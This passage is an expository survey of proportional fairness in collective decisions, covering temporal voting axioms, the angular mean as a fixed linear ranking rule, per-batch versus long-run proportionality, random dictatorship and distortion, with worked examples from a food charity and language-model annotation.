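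*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) solves this problem with a stronger axiom, *FJR+*, which starts from the total satisfaction a group could attain. Suppose six of ten voters form a group, and there are four rounds. The group's most popular option has the approval of four members in the first round, three in the second, three in the third and two in the fourth. If the group chose every winner, it could collect 12 approvals, an average of two per member. Its 60% share of that average is 1.2, so FJR+ requires that at least one member approve at least one winner. EJR guarantees these voters nothing, because no part of the group is large enough and agrees often enough to qualify.

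FJR+ is also easier to check than EJR. Testing whether a sequence satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Testing FJR+ only requires examining, for each possible level of satisfaction, the group of all voters below it. An adjusted version of PAV finds a suitable sequence in polynomial time.

### Ranked ballots

Voters decide what is acceptable when they cast approval ballots, but with rankings somebody has to choose a cutoff, such as counting each voter's first two options as approved. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives the example of annotators who rank a language model's responses to a series of prompts. Half prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Selecting the most common first choice for every prompt would produce only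 concise responses, whereas a proportional selection over six prompts would contain three concise responses, two detailed and one cautious.

To avoid depending on one arbitrary cutoff, Hazon and colleagues require a sequence to be proportional for every cutoff at once. For EJR, this can be impossible even with two voters. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c in every round and the other ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count as approved, each voter can claim half the rounds, so a and c must each win at least once. If the first two places count, both voters approve b in every round. Together they can claim every decision, so one of them must approve all the winners. This is impossible if a and c both win, because the first voter does not approve c and the second does not approve a.

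PJR remains possible if all voters have the same cutoff in every round, but only for a rule given all the rankings in advance. A version of Equal Shares given only the number of rounds in advance can guarantee weak PJR, even if the common cutoff varies from round to round. If each voter may have a different cutoff, no rule can guarantee even weak JR. In that case, serial dictatorship falls short of PJR by at most a limited number of decisions, and Hazon and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on that limit, even with complete knowledge of the future.

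## One fixed scoring rule for repeated random batches

A rule that compensates voters for earlier losses may treat identical cases differently. If a food charity used one to decide which organisations get donations first, the same shelter might come first on Monday and third on Thursday because different voters were due compensation. A *linear ranking rule* avoids this by scoring every item as a weighted sum of its features, with the weights fixed in advance. It then sorts each batch by score.

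Anyone can read the weights of a fixed scoring rule and check a ranking against them, and applying the rule requires no record of past decisions. However, the rule cannot make up for a minority's earlier losses by favoring it in later batches. Baharav and colleagues show that a fixed rule can still give every type its share on average, under an assumption about how the items vary.

### The model and the criterion

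Each item x is a list of at least two numerical features. Type i has a scoring vector θᵢ and a share αᵢ. A mechanism turns this profile of vectors and shares into one collective vector, θ*, which then ranks batch after batch of m items drawn independently from the same distribution. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its rankings, so every vector can be scaled to length one. Each vector is then a point on a circle if there are two features, or on a sphere if there are more.

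The analysis assumes that the voters' vectors are known. In practice, a developer might instead fit one model to everyone's pooled raw judgments, or model each voter separately and have those models vote on every batch. Combining the vectors directly uses more information than either method, so Baharav and colleagues treat it as a best case. If proportionality were impossible here, methods with less information could not be expected to achieve it.

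Let Aᵢ be the number of pairs in a batch that θ* and θᵢ put in the same order. The type's proportionality level in that batch is

Aᵢ / (αᵢ × m(m−1)/2).

*Long-run proportionality* takes the average of this level over random batches, then the minimum over types:

minᵢ E[Aᵢ] / (αᵢ × m(m−1)/2).

The target is a value of at least 1. A batch of ten items has 45 pairs, so a type with a 30% share is due an average of 13.5 pairs per batch. This average doesn't have to be rounded down, because it need not be a whole number.

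### From angles to agreement

The angle between two vectors determines how often they agree, if the items are *spherically symmetric*. This means that the probability density of an item depends only on its distance from the centre, so no direction is more common than another. The derivation has four steps:

1. For items x and y, let z = x − y. A vector θ ranks x above y if the weighted sum of the features of z is positive, which happens when z points less than 90° away from θ.
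2. Since the items have no favoured direction, z is equally likely to point in any direction.
3. Take a second vector at an angle of φ radians from θ. In the plane that contains both, each vector ranks x first for a half circle of directions centred on itself. The second half circle is the first one turned by φ.
4. The two half circles therefore differ on two arcs of length φ, out of a full circle of 2π. The vectors disagree with probability 2φ/2π = φ/π and agree with probability (π − φ)/π.

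Feffer and colleagues proved this for two items. In a batch of m items, every pair has the same probability of agreement, so the expected number of agreed pairs is (π − φ)/π × m(m−1)/2. Pairs that share an item are not independent, but expected values add even without independence.

In the first section, one hotel customer weighted comfort to cheapness at 3 to 1 and the other at 1 to 3. Their vectors are about 53° apart, so they would agree on about 70% of pairs of hotels if the features were spherically symmetric.

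The formula turns a question about fairness into one about distances. Type i gets its due if (π − φᵢ)/π is at least αᵢ, where φᵢ is its angle from the collective vector. That is the same as requiring

φᵢ ≤ (1 − αᵢ)π.

The batch size cancels out. A type with a 30% share must be within 126° of the collective vector, and a type with a 70% share must be within 54°.

### Averaging the vectors

The simplest way to combine vectors is to average them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed this for driverless cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They fitted a vector of weights to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine respondents and took the mean, because a car in an emergency has too little time to consult a million models. Ideally, the summary would reproduce the whole distribution of the respondents' rankings, but there was no straightforward way to find such a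 model. They instead matched the respondents' average score for every possible outcome, which the mean vector does.

To test the summary, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with those of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and in 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count picks the one that most of the rankings favour, so the high match rate shows that the average is a good substitute for majority voting. It isn't evidence that the average treats minorities well.

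Averaging probably seems fair because it is proportional in other settings. If 70% of voters want a budget spent on parks and 30% want it spent on libraries, the average of their proposals gives libraries 30% of the money. In a ranking, however, only the order that the weights produce matters, so a minority can change the weights and still change very few rankings.

Feffer and colleagues measured this effect for a majority and a minority whose members each share one vector. The average lies on the arc between the two vectors. Whenever it disagrees with the majority about a pair, it must therefore agree with the minority, so the minority's share of the disputed pairs is

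(angle from the average to the majority) / (angle between the two groups).

Suppose the shares are 70% and 30% and the groups' vectors are 150° apart. If the majority's vector is (1, 0), the minority's is about (−0.87, 0.5). The weighted average is (0.44, 0.15), because most of the minority's contribution cancels part of the majority's. That average is 18.8° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of the disputed pairs.

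#### When groups misreport their preferences

The 12.5% figure assumes that the two groups report their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the groups as players in a game, where each reports a vector of length one and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector.

In the 150° example, the minority can gain by appearing more moderate. If it reports a vector about 115° from the majority's, it moves the average the furthest it can, to 25.4° from the majority's vector, and wins about 17% of disputes. But the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction. Because it has more than half the weight, it can put the average exactly on its own true vector whatever the minority reports.

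A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of definite reports that neither group would want to change on its own. The majority can always get its way completely, and it would change any report that gave it less, so it wins every dispute in every pure equilibrium. In the example, the minority reports a vector at 90° to the majority's true one, and the majority reports a vector 25.4° off on the other side, so the two distortions cancel.

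A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is 154.6° for a minority of 30% and about 125° for one of 45%. Beyond the limit, at least one group would want to change its report, whatever the two groups had reported.

In the model, people report vectors directly. Moral Machine respondents only chose between outcomes, so they would have found it harder to give false answers that moved the result the way they wanted. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group would not need to coordinate, as long as they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

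They also consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately removes an individual's incentive to lie, but with two groups the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which here means using one randomly drawn person's vector, also removes that incentive, but the other group loses every dispute for as long as that vector stays fixed.

### The angular mean

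The average can be described as the vector of length one that minimises the weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to the types' vectors. Baharav and colleagues replace these distances with angles. Their *angular mean* is the vector that minimises

Σ αᵢ φᵢ².

The difference matters most for types that are far away. The straight line between two points on a circle hardly gets longer as the angle grows from 170° to 180°, so a nearly opposite type has little pull on the average. For a given share, the pull is proportional to sin φ, and a type at 150° pulls half as hard as one at 90°. Under the angular mean, the pull is proportional to φ and keeps growing with the disagreement.

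If two types are separated by an angle φ and the collective vector is at an angle t from the majority, the sum is 0.7t² + 0.3(φ − t)². It is lowest when 0.7t = 0.3(φ − t), so t = 0.3φ. The minority therefore wins exactly 30% of the disputed pairs, whatever the value of φ.

| Angle between groups | Disputed pairs | Minority's share of disputes, average | Minority's share of disputes, angular mean | Minority's agreement on all pairs, average | Minority's agreement on all pairs, angular mean |
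|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 30% | 76% | 77% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 30% | 27% | 42% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The last two columns count the pairs on which the groups agree, as long-run proportionality does. By that measure, the average gives the minority its 30% until the groups are about 146° apart. Someone who counts only the pairs on which the groups disagree would object to the average at every angle in the table.

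#### Why every type is close enough

No such simple formula exists for three or more types, but Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is always within (1 − αᵢ)π of every type i. The angle formula then implies that it satisfies long-run proportionality for every profile and batch size when items are spherically symmetric. The bound was already known for points on a circle, and the new proof covers spheres of any dimension.

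Suppose, for contradiction, that a type with share α is at an angle l > (1 − α)π from the angular mean.

1. Draw the great circle through the angular mean and the type's vector. Starting from the angular mean, travel along it *away* from the type for a distance of 2πα. Since the circle closes on itself, this route approaches the type from the other side, and the new squared angle is at most (2π − 2πα − l)².
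2. The move also changes the angles to the other types. Paths that leave one point in different directions end up no further apart on a sphere than they would on a flat sheet. The law of cosines for flat triangles therefore gives an upper limit on each new squared angle. The limit depends on the direction in which that type lies.
3. The angular mean minimises the sum, so a tiny step along the circle in either direction must leave the sum almost unchanged. This condition makes the terms that depend on the other types' directions cancel when all the limits are added up. (A separate argument rules out an angular mean exactly opposite some type, where the sum has a kink: a step in one direction or the other would always lower it.)
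4. What remains is that the sum changes by at most 4πα((1 − α)π − l). This is negative, because l is greater than (1 − α)π. The new vector therefore has a lower sum than the angular mean, which is impossible.

The theorem applies to whatever vectors people report, so it does not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the 70% and 30% groups are 90° apart and the minority is honest. If the majority reports a vector 38.6° from its true one, in the direction away from the minority, the two reports are 128.6° apart. The angular mean is 30% of the way from the majority's report to the minority's, which is the majority's true vector.

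#### The connection with Squared Kemeny

With two types, the angular mean divides disputed pairs the same way the Squared Kemeny rule does. One can extend that rule's idea to a fixed vector by choosing the vector that minimises the expected squared number of disagreements per batch.

Squaring the number of disagreements means multiplying each pair's result by every pair's result, including its own, and adding the products. If two pairs have no item in common, their results are independent, and the probability of disagreement on both is (φ/π)². In a batch of ten items, 1,260 of the 2,025 products (62%) come from such pairs. With 100 items, 96% do. As batches grow, minimising the expected square therefore becomes almost the same as minimising Σ αᵢ φᵢ².

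Small batches can give a very different result. A batch of two items has only one pair, so the number of disagreements is 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing. The best vector then minimises the sum of *unsquared* angles. For two opposed groups, this is the majority's vector, and the minority has no influence on it.

### When two groups want exactly the opposite

The 180° case shows how the angular mean reaches its target. Suppose 70% of the food charity's volunteers want larger organisations ranked first and 30% want smaller ones first. Nobody cares about distance, the other feature. The two groups' vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their weighted average is (0.4, 0), which produces the majority's ranking every time.

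The angular mean is 54° from the majority and 126° from the minority, so it is either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81). The majority agrees with the resulting ranking on 70% of pairs and the minority on 30%, which are exactly their proportional shares. But the rule achieves this by giving distance more weight than size. Under the first solution, a shelter that is one unit larger and one unit nearer than another scores 0.22 lower (0.59 − 0.81 = −0.22). The minority wanted that order, but it results from the difference in distance, which neither group cares about.

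No other fixed linear rule could do better, because only vectors exactly 54° from the majority's give both groups their proportional share, and all of them put this much weight on features other than size. A charity that could change its rule between batches could rank larger organisations first in seven batches out of ten and smaller ones first in the other three. Its volunteers would get the same percentages without distance affecting the rankings, but the shelters would lose the consistency that made a fixed rule attractive.

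The minority also tends to win the disputes that matter least to it, because distance can outweigh a small difference in size more easily than a large one. If each pair were weighted by its difference in size, the minority's share would be only about 21%.

The angular mean can depend entirely on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose three equally large types have vectors 120° apart on a circle. With only two features, the angular mean coincides with one of the three vectors. That type agrees with every ranking, and each of the others agrees on a third of the pairs. If the items also have a third feature that no type cares about, the angular mean puts all the weight on it. Every type then agrees with the ranking on half the pairs, as it would if the order were random.

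Long-run proportionality allows this because each type is entitled to only a third. More generally, a random order gives every type what it is entitled to on average, unless one type makes up more than half the population. The criterion rules out persistent neglect, but a rule can satisfy it without using anyone's preferences.

### Ties and sudden changes

The model assumes that features vary continuously, so two items in a batch almost never get the same score. But real features such as a patient's number of dependants take only a few values, so ties can occur and the rule needs a fixed way to break them.

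Ties between collective vectors are a more serious problem. In the opposed case with two features, the sum is equally low whether the rule favours distant organisations or nearby ones. With three features, a ring of vectors ties. All of them meet the target, so the choice among them doesn't affect the volunteers' entitlements, but it makes a large difference to the shelters.

A small change in opinion can also switch the rule from one solution to the other. If the minority's vector is 179° clockwise from the majority's, the angular mean is 53.7° clockwise from the majority's. If the minority's vector then moves by 2°, to 179° anticlockwise, the angular mean jumps to 53.7° anticlockwise. The two angular means are 107° apart and disagree on about 60% of pairs. The same change would move the average by only about 1.5°.

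The average has a similar problem when vectors cancel completely, as they do for two opposed groups of equal size. It then has no direction, so the choice of a collective vector is arbitrary.

### Finding the angular mean

Adding up the vectors and rescaling the result gives the average. No such formula is known for the angular mean, so a computer has to search for it, typically by starting from a guess and making small changes that lower the sum of squared angles.

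Such a search can stop before it reaches the vector with the lowest sum overall, which is the only one the theorem covers. In the 150° example with two features, the sum has a second low point at a vector on the longer arc between the two groups, 63° from the majority and 147° from the minority. Every small step from there raises the sum, so a search that reaches this vector stops. The majority agrees with it on only 65% of pairs and the minority on only 18%, so both groups get less than their due.

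Baharav and colleagues note that the average is often a good starting point, from which the search has strong theoretical guarantees. In this example the average is on the short arc, so a search that starts there will find the right vector. Compared with the angular mean, a vector within an angle γ of it reduces any type's agreement by at most a fraction γ/π of the pairs. For an error of 1.8°, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

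### Items that are not symmetric

The guarantee depends on items varying equally in every direction. If distance varies only half as much as size in the opposed case, and both features follow bell curves, the vector (0.59, 0.81) gives the minority about 19% of pairs instead of 30%, because distance less often outweighs size. If distance varied twice as much as size, the minority would get 39% and the majority would fall short, with 61% instead of 70%.

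Rescaling the features can solve this problem. If the designer measures size and distance in units of their typical variation, the items become symmetric again. The designer must also convert the voters' weights to the new units before computing the angular mean. For correlated bell-curve features, a slightly more general transformation has the same effect.

Other distributions cannot be made symmetric in this way. Baharav and colleagues give independent percentile scores as an example of naturally symmetric items, but two such scores fill a square evenly, and a square extends further towards its corners than its sides. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply, although the error can be tiny. In the opposed case, the minority would get 30.2% of pairs and the majority 69.8%.

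Symmetry is hardest to justify when the items come from a selective process. If only large organisations near the city centre apply for donations, size and distance may hardly vary within a batch, and a third feature may determine most of the order. The same weights could then produce shares of agreement quite different from the intended ones. A designer who has a sample of past items can check this by ranking them with the collective vector and counting the pairs on which each type agrees with the ranking.

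## Fairness on average and fairness within each batch

Long-run proportionality averages each type's proportionality level over batches and then takes the minimum over types. Anyone who cares about each batch's result, not only the average, might prefer to take the minimum first.

Suppose two types of equal size have opposite preferences, and there are two equally likely batches. One type wins every pair in the first batch, and the other wins every pair in the second. Their levels are then (2, 0) in the first batch and (0, 2) in the second. Each type averages 1 across the batches, so the minimum of the averages is 1. But the lowest level in each batch is 0, so the average of the minimums is 0.

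The average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. If Lᵢ is type i's level in a random batch, the proof takes two lines:

1. In every batch, minᵢ Lᵢ ≤ Lⱼ for any type j, so E[minᵢ Lᵢ] ≤ E[Lⱼ].
2. This includes the type with the lowest average, so E[minᵢ Lᵢ] ≤ minᵢ E[Lᵢ].

The two quantities are equal if the same type does worst in every batch, and they differ when the worst-off type changes from batch to batch. The order would not matter to someone who simply adds up everyone's satisfaction because, as *Assessing risky social situations* notes, the sum of expected utilities equals the expected sum.

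Baharav and colleagues define *per-batch proportionality* using the average of the minimums, E[minᵢ Lᵢ]. The target is at least 1, as with the long-run criterion.

### Demanding fairness in every batch

A stronger criterion would require every type to get its fair share in every batch. No deterministic rule can meet this criterion with two opposed types and two items. There is only one pair to rank, so whichever item comes first, one type gets nothing.

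Baharav and colleagues show that linear rules fail even in large batches, so the problem is not just that a single pair cannot be divided. Suppose one group of the food charity's volunteers ranks organisations from largest to smallest, the other group ranks them from smallest to largest, and distance rises linearly with size among one day's ten organisations. Unless a linear rule gives all ten the same score, it must rank them in one of these two orders. One group then agrees with the rule on all 45 pairs and the other on none.

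When features vary continuously, the probability that all the items in a batch lie exactly on a line is zero. Per-batch proportionality averages over batches, so exactly collinear batches do not affect it, but nearly collinear ones do because they have positive probability.

### No fixed linear rule is fully proportional per batch

For every batch size of three or more, Baharav and colleagues construct a profile on which every fixed linear rule has a per-batch level below 1. The profile has two opposed types, and the minority is entitled to exactly one pair. Both entitlements are whole numbers, so rounding cannot explain the failure. The proof has two parts:

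1. *The minimum never exceeds 1.* If the minority wins no pairs, its level is 0. If it wins at least one, the majority gets no more than its due.
2. *The minimum is sometimes 0.* Take the direction halfway between the minority's vector and the collective vector. If the items are spread out along that direction, both vectors rank them in the same order, so the majority agrees with no pairs. Moving each item slightly off the line leaves the order unchanged, so this happens with positive probability. (If the collective vector is exactly opposite the minority's, there is no halfway direction, but then the minority never wins a pair.)

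A quantity that never exceeds 1 and is sometimes 0 must average less than 1.

The shortfall can be large in small batches. With three items there are three pairs, so the minority has a third of the population and is due one pair, while the majority is due two. The angular mean gives both types exactly their due on average. If the features follow bell curves, the results for individual batches are:

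| Pairs the minority wins | Probability | Minority's level | Majority's level | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The long-run level is 1, but the per-batch level is only about 0.51. In two batches out of five, one type gets nothing.

### Why the gap shrinks in larger batches

A larger batch contains more pairs, so a type that loses some of them has more chances to win others. Baharav and colleagues prove that for any fixed scoring vector, the per-batch level falls short of the long-run level by at most

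(1/α_min) × √(ln n / (2⌊m/2⌋)),

where α_min is the smallest type's share, n is the number of types and ⌊m/2⌋ is half the batch size, rounded down. Making batches four times as large roughly halves this bound. The theorem doesn't require items to vary equally in every direction, but it only compares the two criteria. If a rule treats a type badly in the long run, larger batches will not help that type.

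For the same two opposed types and the same angular mean, the levels are approximately:

| Items per batch | Long-run level | Per-batch level | Lowest per-batch level the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The theorem is conservative because it must hold for every distribution of items and every profile with the same number of types and the same smallest share.

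The bound depends on the smallest share because a type's level is its agreement divided by its entitlement. A loss of five percentage points of agreement is a tenth of the entitlement of a type with half the population, but five times the entitlement of a type with 1%. With 404 equally large types and 100 items per batch, the bound on the gap is about 99, so it guarantees nothing unless every type's long-run level is above 99, which means agreement on about a quarter of all pairs.

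Baharav and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the number of types. Types with similar vectors tend to do badly in the same batches, so adding similar types need not make the worst result much worse. With the constants in the proof, however, this bound is smaller than the other one only if there are more types than people on Earth.

#### Pairs that share an item

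If the pairs in a batch were independent, the proof would be standard, and the gap would shrink roughly as 1/m instead of 1/√m. But each item appears in m − 1 pairs, so one unusual item can affect many comparisons. In the example with 100 items, the minority's share of the pairs has a standard deviation of about 3.0 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 if the 4,950 pairs were independent.

The proof gets around this by grouping pairs that have no item in common. Four items, for instance, form six pairs, which can be arranged in three groups of two:

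- 1 with 2, and 3 with 4;
- 1 with 3, and 2 with 4;
- 1 with 4, and 2 with 3.

The two pairs within each group are independent, so standard results limit how far the group's average is likely to stray from its expected value. A type's overall agreement is the average of the three group averages, and is an example of a *U-statistic*. The group averages are not independent, but the limit for a single group still applies to their average. With m items, each group has ⌊m/2⌋ independent pairs, which is why ⌊m/2⌋ appears in the bound.

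By the same argument, the probability that a particular type with share α has a level more than t below its average is at most e^(−2⌊m/2⌋α²t²). If a type makes up a third of the population and gets its due on average, it will get less than half its due in at most 6% of batches of 100 items and at most 0.4% of batches of 200.

### Rules that adjust to each batch

The impossibility applies only to rules that use the same weights for every batch. Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule (PSB), which charges types for the places that benefit them, guarantees each type its entitlement, rounded down, in every batch. PSB's per-batch level is therefore at least 1 when all entitlements are whole numbers.

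Suppose three items lie on a line, and a two-thirds majority ranks them x, y, z while the minority ranks them z, y, x. A linear rule can return only one of these two rankings, because it must keep y in the middle. PSB first places x at the top, which uses up the majority's budget. The minority then uses its budget to place z second, so the result is x, z, y. This ranking agrees with the majority on two of the three pairs and with the minority on one, in proportion to their sizes.

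But under PSB, the order of two items can depend on what else is in the batch. If only y and z are available, the majority's larger budget puts y first. Adding x reverses their order. In the charity's case, a small shelter could rank ahead of a medium-sized one just because a large one applied on the same day.

### Before and after a lottery

Another way to share decisions is *random dictatorship*, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn voter. Feffer and colleagues note that this gives a minority a chance of deciding equal to its share of the voters.

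Suppose the charity draws a new volunteer for every batch, and a third of the volunteers want the opposite ranking from the rest. The minority gets three times its due in a third of the batches and nothing in the others, so its average level is 1, as is the majority's. But in every batch one side gets nothing, so the per-batch level is 0. Larger batches don't help, because one volunteer's ranking still decides every pair in the batch.

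The charity could instead draw one volunteer and use that person's preferences permanently. Everyone's prospects before the draw would be the same, but afterwards one side would lose every batch. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that drawing once and drawing for every decision have the same expected effect on each person's welfare. It also proves that one fixed model that answers at random can reproduce this effect, exactly or as closely as desired. A criterion based only on expected welfare therefore cannot distinguish a single draw from a fresh draw for each decision.

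Random dictatorship also requires information that pairwise percentages may not contain. Suppose half of a population ranks three options x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. Random dictatorship chooses x or z with equal probability. If the halves instead rank them y, x, z and z, x, y, it chooses y or z with equal probability. In both populations, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that no method that learns only from pairwise preferences can implement random dictatorship, because different populations can produce the same percentages.

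#### Ex ante and ex post

Economists call fairness before a draw *ex ante* and fairness after it *ex post*. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, discuss three policies for two people, a and b, when two states of the world are equally likely:

| Policy | Incomes of a and b in state 1 | Incomes of a and b in state 2 | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
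|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taking chances | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed winner | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

It seems reasonable to prefer shared fate to taking chances, because shared fate never leaves one person behind the other, and to prefer taking chances to a fixed winner, because taking chances gives both people a chance. But the minimum of the averages gives shared fate and taking chances the same score, and the average of the minimums gives taking chances and a fixed winner the same score. Giving each measure half the weight ranks all three, with scores of 0.5 for shared fate, 0.25 for taking chances and 0 for a fixed winner.

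Gajdos and Maurin prove that a few plausible conditions rule out both a purely ex ante and a purely ex post evaluation, so any acceptable measure must lie strictly between the two whenever they differ. One condition is that a policy is better overall if it is better for each person and in each state. The theorem covers measures that rise whenever anyone's income rises, so it does not directly apply to a minimum, which ignores gains to people who are already better off. The three policies show that the same problem arises with a minimum.

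*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) applies this kind of compromise to individuals. In one example, two brothers have one ticket to the Super Bowl. A coin toss gives them equal chances, but the loser will still envy the winner. In the model, a single number represents how much a person cares about equal chances relative to equal outcomes. Saito cites an experiment in which 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross, or choose between the two at random. A quarter chose the random option.

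People's views may also depend on when they are asked. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that the most common pattern in a laboratory experiment was to choose the ex ante fair option before the draw, then switch to the ex post fair option afterwards. People may be inconsistent over time, or they may follow moral rules that do not depend only on outcomes. Either way, a group that willingly adopts random dictatorship may want to overturn its results.

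Ex post fairness can also be harder to achieve. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to put a shared facility when each person wants it nearby. If two people live two kilometres apart and a coin toss decides whose home gets it, each expects to travel one kilometre. No location or lottery could give both a shorter expected journey. But after the toss, one person must travel two kilometres, twice as far as if the facility were halfway between them. On a line, choosing one of the two outermost people's locations by coin toss always minimises the longest *expected* journey and gives nobody a reason to lie. If the aim is instead to minimise the expected length of the *longest* journey, no procedure that removes the incentive to lie can guarantee a result less than 1.5 times the optimum.

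### Many small decisions and few grave ones

Borodin and Lueger give the example of a group that chooses a restaurant every week. A bad meal matters little and the group will choose again soon, so the long-run standard seems sufficient. If two equally large factions always disagree and a coin toss decides each week, the losing faction gets nothing that week. But over ten weeks the less fortunate faction gets about 75% of its fair share on average, and over 100 weeks about 92%.

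This reasoning assumes that the same people stay in the group and that later wins can make up for earlier losses. A member who leaves after two weeks gains nothing from a fair average over 100 weeks. A charity's volunteers might accept a bad ranking today for better ones later, but if the ranking causes a shelter to close, later rankings cannot repair the damage. The per-batch standard fits better when each batch has lasting consequences.

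Random selection does little to protect a minority when there are only a few important decisions. Under random dictatorship, a 30% minority has a 34% chance of winning none of three independent draws. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and suggest that the ethics of driverless cars may be among them.

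Differences in stakes make the problem worse. If nine people slightly prefer an option that would greatly harm a tenth person, random dictatorship still chooses it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, total welfare can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible amount. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, which cover subjects such as kidney allocation and food donation.

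The per-batch standard cannot help with a single yes/no decision, however grave. If two groups disagree, the per-batch level is 0 under every rule.

When a decision has several parts, a group can often have both kinds of fairness. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient method for choosing a committee by lottery. Before the draw, the lottery meets several fair-share criteria for individuals and groups, and every committee it can select satisfies extended justified representation.

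For a series of decisions, an intermediate option is to require fairness on average over a limited period. Hazon and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies to every group over every unbroken run of rounds, so a group that does well at the start is still protected from long neglect later. A charity could similarly check each type's average level every month. The period should be short enough that volunteers who lose in one batch will still be there to be compensated in later ones.

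## Worst-case profiles and measured performance

A designer who must choose a rule before knowing whose preferences it will combine may want a guarantee that holds for every population. A rule's worst-case guarantee on long-run proportionality is the lowest level it attains over all profiles or, if there is no lowest level, the value its levels approach from above.

### The best possible guarantee

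No rule can have a guarantee above 1. Suppose two types, each with half the population, want opposite rankings. Whichever way a rule orders a pair of items, exactly one type agrees, so the two types' shares of agreement add up to 100%. Each type is due 50%, so a rule that gives one type more than that gives the other less. This limit applies to both fixed rules and rules that adjust to each batch.

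The average of the voters' scoring vectors has a guarantee of 0, since a minority directly opposed to the majority agrees with the result on no pairs. The angular mean has a guarantee of exactly 1 when items are spherically symmetric. Baharav and colleagues proved that it gives every type at least its proportional share, and no method can guarantee more when voters are split into two directly opposed halves.

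A random order, drawn afresh for each batch, agrees with each person on half the pairs on average. Its level is lowest when one type makes up almost the whole population and is due agreement on almost every pair, so its guarantee is 1/2. By this measure, a random order is better than averaging the vectors, although a nearly unanimous population would much prefer the average.

### Distortion

The other main worst-case measure in this field, *distortion*, concerns total welfare. A ranking shows which option a voter prefers but not by how much, so a rule that uses only rankings may choose an option worth little to most people. Distortion is the highest total welfare any option could provide, divided by the total welfare the rule's choice provides, in the worst case over all values consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and higher numbers are worse. A rule's overall distortion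 is its highest distortion on any profile.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the measure with two options, a and b. Suppose 50 voters prefer a and 50 prefer b, and each voter's values for the two options add up to 1. The rankings alone give no reason to favour either option, so suppose a rule that uses only rankings picks a. The supporters of a may value each option at about 1/2, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a is then worth about 25 in total and b about 75, so the distortion is about 3. Tossing a coin would produce an expected total of 50 and reduce the distortion to about 1.5.

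Rankings would be almost useless for this purpose without a limit on the sum of each voter's values, because a few voters might care enormously and the rest not at all. Even with the limit, the loss can be large. *Plurality* elects the option that the most voters rank first. With ten options and 1,000 voters, the winner has at least 100 first places. Each of those voters values the winner at 0.1 or more, so it is worth at least 10 in total. No option can be worth more than 1,000, so the distortion is at most 100. Plurality's worst-case distortion grows with the square of the number of options, and no rule without randomness has a slower rate of growth. Halpern and colleagues apply the same measure to language models trained on pairwise comparisons.

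Minimising distortion and achieving proportionality are different aims, since total welfare can be highest when a minority gets nothing. But when the strength of voters' preferences is unknown, minimising distortion can help a minority. If 90 voters want a and ten want b, the lottery with the lowest distortion gives b about a 16% chance, more than the minority's 10% share of the vote. Option b gets this chance because the ten might feel strongly while the 90 are almost indifferent, not because the ten have a claim to a share.

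*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) compares distortion with a fairness measure that, like distortion, allows for hidden values. For each alternative to the chosen outcome, the measure divides what each voter would get from the alternative by what they get from the chosen outcome, then averages these ratios over all voters. The score is the highest average for any alternative. The best possible score is 1, and the score is infinite if any voter gets nothing from the chosen outcome but would get something from an alternative.

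In one example, three voters rank three options a > b > c, b > a > c and a > c > b. The lottery with the lowest distortion picks a 58.8% of the time and b 41.2%, while the fairest lottery picks a 58.6% of the time and b 41.4%. The two lotteries are almost the same here. In the worst case, however, the best achievable distortion for a lottery grows with the square root of the number of options, while the best achievable fairness score grows only with the logarithm of that number.

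### Five rules on three datasets

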